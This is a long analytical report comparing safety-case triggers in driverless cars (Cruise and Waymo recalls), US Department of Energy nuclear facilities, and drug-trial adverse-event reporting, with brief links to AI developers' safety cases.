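On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and said in its filing that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

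Cruise's argument depended on something like the claim that, after a collision, a car moves only if moving will not add to the harm. One crash was enough to refute that claim, but not a claim about how often Cruise's cars seriously injured people. Cruise estimated in the filing that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, so on that estimate the chance of at least one such crash by then was about 5% to 39%.

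Reviewers could have checked how often Cruise's software correctly identified the type of impact in minor and simulated collisions, with a threshold of one for any mistake that made the car move when it should have stayed still. A count of dragged pedestrians would have given no warning, because it would have stayed at zero until the day of the crash. Cruise could have written the better indicator in advance, but only if someone had thought of moving after a crash as a separate hazard.

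The estimate also shows why a rare failure becomes urgent as a fleet grows. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, reported that Cruise's rival Waymo was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). At that pace, a failure as frequent as Cruise's would occur every 5 to 50 weeks.

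Cruise did not halt driverless service across the country until 26 October, two days after California suspended its driverless permits. Its first written reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. A regulator can make little use of an indicator if the company that holds the data does not report the result.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's taxis began driving on too early after stopping. In its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting for a bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

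The relevant claim is that a car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals, and the first early departure contradicted it. Waymo instead defended the claim that a November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard, since drivers of all kinds illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year in Austin, Texas, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. The school district had counted 24 passes by Waymo cars by mid-January 2026, but Waymo has only a small share of the traffic. A fair comparison needs the number of times its cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded for every vehicle.

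Waymo could easily have written an indicator for this beforehand, because traffic law already defines the event. It also had much of the monitoring and review process that such an indicator needs. Its field monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rising rate of such events. On 30 October a safety committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the last car received it on 17 November, 56 days after the first case. The filing contains no threshold that would have forced an earlier decision, and the cars kept running. A leading indicator might have caught the fault before release. Engineers could have replayed recorded drives through the new software and counted how often it classified the car as blocking a stopped school bus.

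Outsiders found the problem in other ways. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a news report about a case in Atlanta. The same case led the Austin school district to review its bus camera footage, and it found passes that its own drivers had never reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In November the district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about four hours each morning and each afternoon on school days. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's demand. It was more cautious about a later fault that could send its cars into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed the remedy for that fault, according to NHTSA.

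The passes continued after the fix. In its filing of 10 December, Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. The district had already listed 19 incidents in a November letter, five of them after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. The cars in some of those five incidents may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain the further cases in December and January. Atlanta's figures also vary. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives six, while Education Week (2026) reports nine since May 2025. If any of the nine happened that spring, the August release cannot have caused them.

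At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The event contradicted the claim that remote staff answer such questions correctly. The camera on the bus recorded it, but an indicator based only on the car's own log could have missed it, because the log would contain the assistant's answer that there was no active school bus.

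*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (Thomas, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it has identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it is keeping the total confidential. These incidents contradict a claim that the updated cars always stay stopped. They do not show that the fix had no effect, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny could not check this (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix fell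 short, and it could ask for another recall if it did.

### Counting surprises

Indicators catch only the failures someone thought to measure. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that roads are so varied, and the software so complex, that no set of indicators may be enough. They propose adding "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the other indicators are working. One counts harmful events that happened without a warning from any lower-level indicator. If Cruise had no indicator for misread collisions, its crash would have counted as one of these. Another counts cases in which a company responds to a violation and the same violation happens again, which closely matches Waymo's violations around school buses. A third records when new violations arrive before staff have finished analysing the earlier ones, a sign that the operator should restrict the cars immediately.

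Counting surprises can show how many are left, though not what the next one will be. Suppose a fleet is exposed to 1,000 different kinds of failure, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The fleet will meet a failure about every 100,000 miles, and repairing ten kinds will lower the overall rate by only 1%. The operator could truthfully say it had fixed every fault it found, even though the rate of surprises had barely changed. If its safety case claimed that few serious faults remained, the steady rate would be a reason to reopen the case.

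The method still needs people to recognise a surprise and record it as one. It works best when they include near misses, because otherwise each data point requires an injury. Ratiu and colleagues present their list as incomplete and have not yet validated it.

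## Nuclear facilities: declaring that the safety analysis may be inadequate

The US Department of Energy (DOE) requires any company that runs one of its nuclear facilities to respond if it learns that its safety analysis may be wrong. The company must make sure the facility is in a safe condition while it finds out whether the analysis is wrong. An arithmetic mistake in an old report can be enough to trigger this requirement, even if nobody has been hurt and no equipment has failed.

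The requirement covers weapons plants, national laboratories and waste sites, most of which contractors run for DOE. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial power stations instead.

### The analysis and the three ways to doubt it

Before a facility with a significant amount of radioactive material can open, the contractor must write a documented safety analysis and the Department of Energy (DOE) must approve it. The regulation, which *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) last amended, defines this document as an analysis of the extent to which the facility can operate safely. The analysis describes the conditions, the safe boundaries and the controls on each hazard, and the contractor must then work within them. It serves as a safety case whose top claim is that the facility is safe to operate inside those boundaries.

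The analysis can't describe every possible accident, so it works through a few severe ones meant to cover, or "bound", a broad class of milder ones. A potential inadequacy exists when the analysis may not be bounding or may be inadequate in some other way. This is a lower bar than "materially undermined", the wording in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) gives three routes to a declaration:

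- Someone finds that the facility differs from the analysis. The guide's example is an analysis that lists three pumps when the facility has two.
- An operating event or incident casts doubt on the analysis.
- New information arrives, sometimes from outside. It may reveal a wrong input value, an invalid assumption, an unsuitable model or a calculation error.

The faulty scale in the lift example would come under new information.

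A contractor should declare a potential inadequacy when an event contradicts an assumption in the safety analysis, regardless of how much damage the event did. If the analysis already assumes that a pump will sometimes fail, a failed pump only needs a repair. But if the pump fails because of a kind of corrosion that the analysis left out, the contractor should make the declaration.

The contractor makes the decision and also bears the cost of any interruption. To reduce the reluctance this creates, the guide says that nobody should treat the evaluation of a possible inadequacy as a judgement that the contractor did something wrong, but that failing to evaluate one properly may count against the contractor.

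### From the declaration back to normal operation

The regulation requires four actions: make the facility safe, notify DOE, determine whether there is an "unreviewed safety question", and submit an evaluation of the situation's safety before lifting any restrictions. The guide recommends taking them in that order and suggests time limits.

| Step | Time limit in the guide |
|---|---|
| Investigate whether to declare | 7 days, or no delay if the inadequacy is already clear |
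| Put the facility in a safe condition | Immediately on declaration |
| Notify DOE in writing | Once the facility is safe; no number of days |
| Determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question | 7 days from the declaration |
| Submit the evaluation of the situation's safety | 30 days if there is such a question, unless the facility is in a mode where the problem poses no hazard; otherwise no limit |
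| Operate under a temporary justification | 12 months |

The contractor can sometimes put the facility in a safe condition without shutting it down. It may stop work in one area, or post people to watch for fires if the doubt is about a sprinkler system. It may keep operating normally if engineers can show that the affected equipment will still do its job. DOE doesn't have to approve the restrictions, but it can order different ones.

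The contractor then determines whether there is an unreviewed safety question by asking whether the newly discovered condition could:

1. increase the probability of an accident that the analysis covers;
2. increase the consequences of such an accident;
3. increase the probability that equipment important to safety malfunctions in a way the analysis covers;
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
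5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a different type of malfunction in that equipment.

DOE designed these questions for planned changes, so the contractor has to treat the situation it has found as if it were a proposed change. In the pump example, it imagines a proposal to remove the third pump. If any answer is yes, that proposal would have needed DOE's approval, and so does the situation the contractor has found. If all six answers are no, the contractor could have removed the pump without DOE's approval.

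The first four questions compare the risk with the level DOE approved, and the last two test for novelty. For the first four, only a "discernible" increase counts. Analysts usually sort accidents into broad bands, such as "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", and a move to a worse band is discernible. An increase is also discernible if it is obvious to an engineer, as when a safety device has to work in harsher conditions than its makers qualified it for. Several increases could each be too small to count and still add up. Until 2020 the definition also covered reductions in the "margin of safety". DOE dropped that criterion because it was vague and had never produced a positive result that the other criteria missed. DOE promised only to consider more guidance on cumulative changes.

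A positive determination means that DOE, rather than the contractor, has to approve what happens next, but the facility isn't necessarily unsafe. The regulation's definition is broader than the six questions, since it also counts any situation in which the analysis "may be otherwise inadequate". Read literally, this clause would make the determination positive for almost every declaration. The guide avoids this by applying the six questions to such cases too.

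The restrictions stay in place until the contractor submits its safety evaluation of the situation and, after a positive determination, until DOE approves it. The contractor therefore has to justify returning to normal operation. Waymo's taxis, by contrast, kept running around school buses while the company looked for the fault, so anyone who wanted them stopped had to argue for it. If a DOE contractor can't resolve the problem within about a month and has a strong need to keep operating, it can ask DOE to approve a justification for continued operation, with temporary safeguards and a fixed end point.

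The guide's time limits become binding only when they are included in a contractor's written procedure, which DOE must approve and the contractor must follow. The regulation itself only requires the contractor to report the result of its determination "promptly". It also forbids contractors to simplify the process for facilities they consider less hazardous, although it allows this for many other safety requirements.

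### When new information is mature enough to act on

Most new information falls between a rumour that a calculation is wrong, which shouldn't stop work at a plutonium laboratory, and an approved report that it is wrong, which should. Under the guide, contractors need not consider a declaration while the information is unconfirmed, but must start considering one as soon as there is credible reason to think the analysis may be inadequate. They may take up to seven days to check, or longer if DOE agrees, but should not use that time to work out how inadequate the analysis is or to design a remedy.

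The facility may run without new restrictions during the check, because temporary controls are optional until the declaration. A contractor can therefore postpone the whole procedure by calling the information immature.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020) examines how contractors used this freedom. The Board is an independent federal agency that advises DOE on safety but can't give it orders. Its staff compared the procedures for 13 operations at 11 sites and obtained records from four of them, mostly covering two to three years between 2016 and 2020.

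| Site | Cases examined | Declarations | Average days to decide whether to declare | Average days from declaration to determination | Average days from determination to evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 80 | 20 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36 |
| Pantex | 98 | 54 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 41.7 |
| Savannah River | 22 | 17 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 49 |
| Y-12 | 50 | 15 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 33 |

The guide in force at the time recommended "hours to days but not weeks" for the first two steps and no more than a month for the evaluation after a positive determination. Evaluations took more than a month on average at all four sites, and one at Savannah River took 330 days. The slowest decision on whether to declare a possible inadequacy, at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, took 109 days.

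The records also support some kind of filter. Los Alamos examined 80 cases and declared 20, so immediate restrictions in every case would have been unnecessary three times out of four. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, staff made about 27 declarations a year, or one every two weeks, which is too often for each one to require a full shutdown.

The sites' own time limits for deciding whether to declare bore little relation to the danger. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico, allowed three business days, although none of the accidents in its analysis would expose the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, DOE's guideline figure, even without safeguards. Pantex and Los Alamos, where some accidents could far exceed that dose, allowed ten business days and 15 calendar days respectively. The waste store's limit was short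 to reduce disruption to waste shipments, not for safety reasons.

Some of the delay came before the formal process began and never appeared in the records. On 11 June 2018 the Board's staff told Los Alamos of a concern about figures it used to estimate radiation doses from one form of plutonium. The laboratory held internal meetings and entered its formal process 37 days later. That process took 28 days, nearly twice the laboratory's limit. On 15 August, 65 days after hearing of the concern, the laboratory declared a potential inadequacy and restricted operations. The Board's staff called the first 37 days a "pre-new-information" phase and said it was contrary to the regulation.

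Savannah River has the best average in the table, but it started counting days only when an employee signed the form describing the problem. Its records show one declaration as taking zero days, although the problem had come to light about nine days earlier. Pantex generally treated a warning from the laboratories that design the weapons as mature only when a formal notice arrived. The Board's staff saw cases in which work continued until the paperwork came, even though people at the plant already knew of the concern.

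A time limit does little good if the organisation bound by it decides when it starts. It would be better to start it when anyone at the site first receives the concern, whether or not they believe it. More unfounded concerns would then start the time limit, but each would require only a few days of checking if restrictions begin later.

DOE headquarters had also become less able to notice delays. In October 2017, over the Board's objection, DOE stopped requiring contractors to file these declarations in its central incident-reporting system. Most sites told the local DOE representative, some by telephone, but the Board's staff found no formal channel to headquarters.

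### DOE's reply

The Board sent the staff review to DOE in July 2020 for information only. In Recommendation 2020-1 that February, the Board had formally asked DOE to make key guidance on unreviewed safety questions binding. The Department of Energy (2020) replied that June, partially accepting three parts of the recommendation and rejecting five others, saying it was still revising the regulation on those five topics. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2021) described this as a rejection of most of the recommendation. The revised regulation came out in October 2020 and contained no time limits.

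The Board reaffirmed and revised its recommendation in June 2021, and the Department of Energy (DOE) accepted it that September, according to the chronology in DOE's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2024). DOE agreed to address the Board's technical concerns but would not commit to any particular change in the regulation.

The most concrete improvement was the July 2022 guide, which replaced "hours to days but not weeks" with seven days. Under the guide, contractors should also notify the relevant chief of nuclear safety, which partly closes the gap in reporting. Both changes are still guidance. DOE also promised a new order on safety analyses, and an order can bind contractors through their contracts. In March 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that work on this order had stopped over the past year and that DOE had not answered its August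 2025 letter on the subject.

### New requirements, better tools and the earthquake example

Under the guide, a contractor doesn't have to consider a declaration merely because DOE has introduced a new requirement or analysts have begun using a better method. A different method will usually produce a different number, even if nobody made a mistake. If every improvement forced a declaration, contractors would have a reason to avoid better methods. But a new method can also reveal a real danger, such as one from earthquakes, so the exemption ends when it becomes apparent that the existing analysis may not be bounding.

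After an exchange with the Board, the Department of Energy had to clarify how this applied to earthquakes. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) gives the example of a site reviewing its natural hazards, as sites then did every ten years. If the reviewers conclude that the earthquake study is out of date and order a new one, no declaration is needed, because that conclusion does not show whether the danger has grown. If the new study indicates stronger or more frequent shaking than the safety analysis may cover, that result is new information and the contractor must follow the procedure, even if the increase becomes apparent before the study is finished.

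After the declaration, engineers have to work out whether the building and its safety equipment would survive the stronger shaking. DOE accepts that this will probably take more than seven days and allows the contractor to ask for an extension. DOE also says restrictions are often unnecessary until there is evidence that some equipment could fail. This is reasonable, because buildings can often withstand more than their designers assumed and a damaging earthquake is unlikely in any given month. But it reverses the usual order of the procedure, because the facility runs normally while engineers investigate, and an extension has no fixed length.

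AI developers face the same problem when someone publishes a better way of drawing out a model's abilities. By DOE's reasoning, the first sign of a score above the pass mark would be a trigger, even before the evaluators had finished testing, but the publication itself would not.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy relaxed the rules on natural hazards. Its *Facility Safety* (2026) requires a review only every 20 years, or sooner if data or methods change significantly. It requires no further evaluation if the new average estimate of a hazard is within one standard deviation of the old one.

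Under the second change, oddly, the less certain the original study was, the more the estimated danger can grow before the contractor has to evaluate it further. Suppose the old study put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation just as large. A new estimate of 1 in 5,500 would need no further evaluation, although the chance has nearly doubled. If the old study had been five times more precise, the same new estimate would be about four standard deviations away and the contractor would have to evaluate it. The test also measures how far the new estimate is from the old one, but the safety argument depends on whether the analysis still covers the hazard. The regulation takes precedence over an order, so a contractor that knew its analysis might not cover the new estimate would presumably still have to declare that. The order does not explain how its test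 relates to the regulation.

### Changes to the rules and their oversight in 2025 and 2026

The regulation has survived a period of deregulation. A presidential order required the Department of Energy (DOE) to attach expiry dates to many of its rules, but DOE's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) leaves this one out. Contractors' financial protection against nuclear accidents depends on the regulation, and DOE feared that an expiry date would unsettle the market. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still listed the 2022 guide as the current version in February 2026.

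DOE has changed more of the directives beneath the regulation. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that DOE had overhauled a set of them to speed up the development of new reactors, and had shared them with the companies concerned before the public could see them. A new DOE policy replaces the usual directives with separate ones for test reactors, fuel plants and some other facilities. Officials still approve those facilities' safety analyses under the same regulation, so the duty to declare a potential inadequacy should remain, but the seven-day limits may not, because they appear only in a guide that belongs to the usual set.

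Outside scrutiny has become harder as well. In December 2025 the DOE agency that runs the weapons sites cancelled its directives for a headquarters review of nuclear safety, which had taken place every two years for nearly two decades. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. By law the Board is entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to the information it considers necessary. Its staff found the 2016 to 2020 delays by going through the sites' own records, and they would need similar access to find out whether the seven-day limits have made any difference.

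## Drug trials: whether a harmful reaction was expected

People in drug trials often fall ill, sometimes because of the drug but often because of the disease under study or something unrelated. Regulators could not cope with an urgent report about every illness, so they use a novelty threshold. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, must send an urgent report when a serious reaction to the drug differs from the ones it has already listed.

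A trial is acceptable only while its expected benefits justify its foreseeable risks. The argument for running it therefore depends on the claim that the sponsor knows which serious reactions the drug causes and roughly how often. A serious reaction missing from the sponsor's list of expected reactions is evidence against that claim, even if the drug turns out to be worth its risks.

### Serious, suspected and unexpected

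An adverse event is any medical harm that follows the use of a drug, whatever its cause. Under the US regulation, 21 CFR 312.32, which appears online as eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the sponsor has to settle three questions about each event:

1. Is it serious? An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts the patient at immediate risk of death, requires a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors may also count an event that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.
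2. Is it suspected? There has to be evidence suggesting that the drug caused it.
3. Is it unexpected? An event is unexpected if the sponsor's safety document does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form.

An event requires an urgent, or "expedited", report only if it is serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug. A stroke unrelated to the drug is not evidence about the drug's safety. The case for the trial already accounts for a known reaction at its known rate, and a new but mild rash is unlikely to change that case. The sponsor still has to keep records of such events and review the accumulated evidence.

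A reaction can be severe without being serious. The European Commission's guidance on clinical trials gives the example of a headache that stops someone from doing anything all day. Seriousness also depends on what happened rather than what might have happened. A reaction that would have been fatal in a worse form does not count as life-threatening, so many near misses never reach the third question.

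The definitions follow a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes it as *ICH E2A Clinical safety data management* and lists it as the current version. Under ICH E2A, a reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity is not consistent with the applicable product information. The EU's definition adds the reaction's outcome to these criteria.

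The EU and the United States differ on who decides whether the drug is suspected of causing a reaction. An annex to *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the EU's law on clinical trials, forbids the sponsor to downgrade the opinion of the investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at a site. In the United States the sponsor decides, according to *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft from the Food and Drug Administration. The European rule protects better against a sponsor that is reluctant to acknowledge a problem, but it probably also produces more reports in which the doctor was merely unsure.

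The deadlines look the same on both sides of the Atlantic, but they start at different moments.

| | Fatal or life-threatening | Other serious reactions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 7 days after the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction | 15 days after the sponsor becomes aware of it |
| United States | 7 days after the sponsor first receives the information | 15 days after the sponsor determines that the information qualifies |

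The European figures come from *Safety Reporting in the Context of a Clinical Trial*, a chapter of the EU regulation, which also gives the investigator 24 hours to tell the sponsor about most serious events. The American 15-day limit starts only when the sponsor decides that a non-fatal reaction qualifies. The sponsor must review safety information "promptly" but has no fixed deadline for that decision. The procedure at Savannah River had the same weakness, because its time limit started only when an employee signed a form.

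An expedited report does not stop a trial, so patients normally keep taking the drug in the meantime. A separate article of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* requires the sponsor and the investigator to take urgent measures to protect patients if an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefits and risks. They do not need permission first, but the sponsor must notify the countries concerned within seven days of taking the measures.

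### The list that defines "expected"

European regulators call the document used to answer the third question the reference safety information. The sponsor writes it as a table of the serious reactions it considers expected, with the frequency of each. For an unapproved drug, the table is a separate section of the investigator's brochure, which summarises what the sponsor knows about the drug for the doctors in the trial. For an approved drug in its approved use, the list of side effects in the official product information takes the table's place. The US regulation simply refers to the investigator's brochure.

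The European guidance includes a model table for an imaginary drug that 328 people have taken. Three of its rows show how it works.

| Reaction | Patients affected | Fatal cases | Life-threatening cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intestinal perforation | 9 (2.7%) | 3 | 6 |
| Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle | 33 (10.0%) | Not expected | 2 |
| Rise in ALT, a liver enzyme | 12 (3.6%) | Not expected | Not expected |

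Suppose a patient in the next trial develops myocarditis and recovers in hospital. The reaction is serious but expected, so the sponsor includes it in the annual safety report. If the patient dies, the sponsor has seven days to report the death, because the table does not list fatal myocarditis.

A reaction is "expected" if the table lists it, whether or not it surprised anyone. A drug that suppresses the immune system will predictably lead to infections, but the sponsor may list only the particular infections that patients have had. The US regulation likewise treats a reaction as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as a known problem with similar drugs or as a likely result of the drug's pharmacology. The sponsor has to report the first case even if a pharmacologist predicted it years earlier. This is sensible, because someone can predict that a drug may damage the heart without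 knowing how often or how badly it will do so.

Under the European guidance, a reaction normally goes on the list of expected reactions only after more than one case has been observed and there is reasonable evidence that the drug caused it. Early in a drug's development the list may be empty, and then every serious suspected reaction counts as unexpected. Sponsors can't assume that young children will react as adults do, so the list for children under 12 has to be based on experience with children.

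Doctors treating patients need to know about every plausible danger, but a list used to filter reports should contain only well-established ones. CTFG's *Question and Answers to the Safety in Clinical Trials* (2013), from a group of European regulators, acknowledged that reference safety information had several purposes and that official documents defined it in slightly different ways. The current guidance separates the two uses by putting predicted reactions, single cases and unexpected deaths elsewhere in the brochure, where doctors can read about them but their inclusion does not make the next case "expected".

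### When a listed reaction still counts as new

In the US regulation's example, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) already contained almost the same example, so this part of the test has been stable for a quarter of a century.

A reaction can also be unexpected because it is more specific than what the brochure lists. If the brochure lists strokes in general, a stroke caused by a travelling blood clot is unexpected. The detail matters because some strokes are caused by bleeding instead, and doctors who learn that a drug causes clots can watch for them and may stop giving it to patients prone to them.

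A more detailed description doesn't always make a reaction unexpected. Under the European guidance, atrial fibrillation is unexpected if the list contains only the broader "supraventricular cardiac arrhythmia", but pneumonia in the upper right lung is expected if the list contains "pneumonia", because the guidance treats those two terms as names for the same thing. Sponsors have to use terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, which settles many of these cases but leaves some to judgement. The guidance also bans entries as vague as "infections" or "arrhythmia". The same rule would have kept "malfunction of the car" off the lift's hazard list.

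Drug regulators also treat an increase in the rate of a known reaction as new information, which a simple novelty threshold would miss. The European guidance counts a listed reaction as unexpected if it occurs more often than the list states, and the US regulation requires a report of any "clinically important" increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction.

Neither rule sets a numerical threshold, and small trials make the judgement difficult. Suppose 12 of the next 200 patients on the imaginary drug suffer an intestinal perforation. That is 6%, more than twice the listed rate of 2.7%, but the listed rate is based on only nine cases. If the true rate were the same in both groups, chance alone would put at least 12 of the 21 perforations in the second group about 6% of the time. It still makes sense for the sponsor to report now, even though the increase may be due to chance, because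 waiting for stronger statistical evidence would mean waiting for more perforations.

### Three kinds of evidence that a drug is to blame

The second question, whether to suspect the drug, is often harder than the third. The US regulation gives three examples of evidence sufficient to suspect it, which differ in how many cases the sponsor needs.

One case is enough to suspect the drug if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. The regulation names angioedema (swelling under the skin), liver injury and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. These conditions have so few other causes that a single case is good evidence that the drug caused it.

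One or more cases may be enough to suggest that the drug caused an event if the event, such as a ruptured tendon, is not usually associated with drugs and is rare among the people taking this one. One rupture might be a sporting injury, but a second in a small trial would be hard to explain as coincidence.

The third kind of evidence appears only when the sponsor pools its data. Older people have heart attacks whether or not they are in a trial, so a single heart attack can't show that the drug caused it. The sponsor has to compare the number of heart attacks among patients taking the drug with the number in a control group.

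Suppose a trial gives the drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000, and the drug group has eight heart attacks while the placebo group has three. If the drug had no effect, the drug group would have at least eight of the 11 heart attacks about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Now suppose that three such trials together have 24 heart attacks on the drug and nine on the placebo. The ratio is the same, but if the drug had no effect, the drug groups would have at least 24 of the 33 only about 0.7% of the time. An organisation that reviewed its incidents one at a time would have missed this evidence, because it would have dismissed each of the 24 heart attacks.

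To make this comparison, someone has to know which patients received the drug. Most large trials keep that secret so that it cannot influence the results. For a single unexpected reaction, the EU allows the sponsor to look up that patient's treatment while keeping it from the people running the trial. Pooled comparisons reveal more, so the sponsor has to choose who may see the data and how often.

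If death is the outcome the trial measures, the sponsor ordinarily reports deaths as the trial's plan specifies instead of sending an urgent report about each one. The sponsor still sends an urgent report if evidence suggests that the drug caused the death, such as a death from a severe allergic reaction.

### Most urgent reports told the FDA nothing useful

From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's office for cancer and blood-disease drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year, nearly 50 a day. In 2010 the FDA issued the current version of the regulation, which includes the three examples of evidence, partly to improve the quality of reports. The number of reports per drug application rose slightly afterwards.

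FDA officials then audited a random sample of 160 reports the office received in 2015. Only 22, or 14%, were informative. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation, the other 86% were uninformative or did not meet the FDA's criteria. Given the sample size, the true share of informative reports that year was probably between 9% and 20%. The audit is more than ten years old, and the share may be higher in other kinds of trial, because cancer patients are often gravely ill for reasons unrelated to the drug.

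In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jonathan Jarow, one of the officials who led the audit, says sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. Sponsors have reason to over-report because they may be blamed for the next patient's injury if they fail to report a dangerous reaction, while an unnecessary report does them little harm. Under the regulation, a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm, much as the US Department of Energy tells its contractors that investigating a possible flaw implies no wrongdoing. This encourages honest reporting, but it also removes a reason to hold back unnecessary reports.

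Much of the burden falls on people other than the sponsor. The sponsor must send each report to every investigator who is using the drug in its trials, and NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* tells researchers at the US National Institutes of Health to pass all of these reports to the ethics board that oversees their trial. In a small survey from before the 2010 rule took effect, trial sites spent a median of 15 minutes on each report. At that rate, one report sent to 200 sites takes 50 hours of staff time. The greater danger is that doctors who have read several useless reports will skim the next one.

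The FDA's newest guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), came out in December 2025 and finalises the 2021 draft. It keeps the same three criteria for an urgent report (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*). The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists the main changes, which include ways to analyse pooled data while revealing fewer patients' treatments, and new advice for small programmes and rare diseases. The guidance is not binding, and it is too recent to know whether reports will improve.

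ICH has also updated its advice, but EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) covers drugs already on the market, so ICH E2A remains the guideline for trials.

### A longer list means fewer reports

Once a sponsor has added a reaction to its list of expected reactions, similar cases no longer need an urgent report. According to the EU regulation, changing the list changes the number of reports. A sponsor could therefore avoid work and bad publicity by listing as many reactions as possible. A company with shareholders has a further motive, because adverse event reports can be material facts for investors.

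Several European rules work against this:

- Regulators have to approve any change to the list, and the sponsor must keep using the old list until they do. The guidance expects approval to take no more than about three months.
- The list in force when the reaction happened decides whether it was expected. A sponsor can't add the reaction afterwards and then withdraw the report.
- The sponsor should update the list only once a year, after analysing the accumulated cases, and has to justify each addition.
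- An unapproved drug's list may never include a fatal reaction. Even if two patients have already died of the same reaction, a third death still requires an urgent report.
- When a sponsor adds a reaction, it should also update its statement of the drug's benefits and risks and propose ways of reducing the danger.

The last of these rules connects the list to the safety argument by requiring the sponsor to explain why the trial is still justified, given the known reaction, before it stops sending urgent reports about that reaction. Without this requirement, a sponsor could come to accept a reaction just by calling it "expected".

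Drug companies have objected to the need for prior approval. EFPIA (2016), the European industry's trade association, complained that national regulators approved the same change at different times, so nobody could say when it took effect across the EU, and that the wait delayed safety information for doctors, ethics committees and patients. Current guidance addresses much of this. A new list generally takes effect for a trial once the first country concerned has approved it. Sponsors can also add urgent warnings to other parts of the brochure at any time, so the warnings reach doctors quickly even though the list used to filter reports changes slowly.

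The rules have not eliminated under-reporting. *Reference Safety Information (RSI) for Clinical Trials- Part III* (2021), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, reports that even after European regulators had issued extra guidance, its inspectors were still finding unreported reactions, and trials without adequate measures to reduce risk, because sponsors had used the list incorrectly. The American audit found the opposite problem, too many useless reports, but a sponsor that sends hundreds of these may still leave out an important one.

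### Could a system card do the same job?

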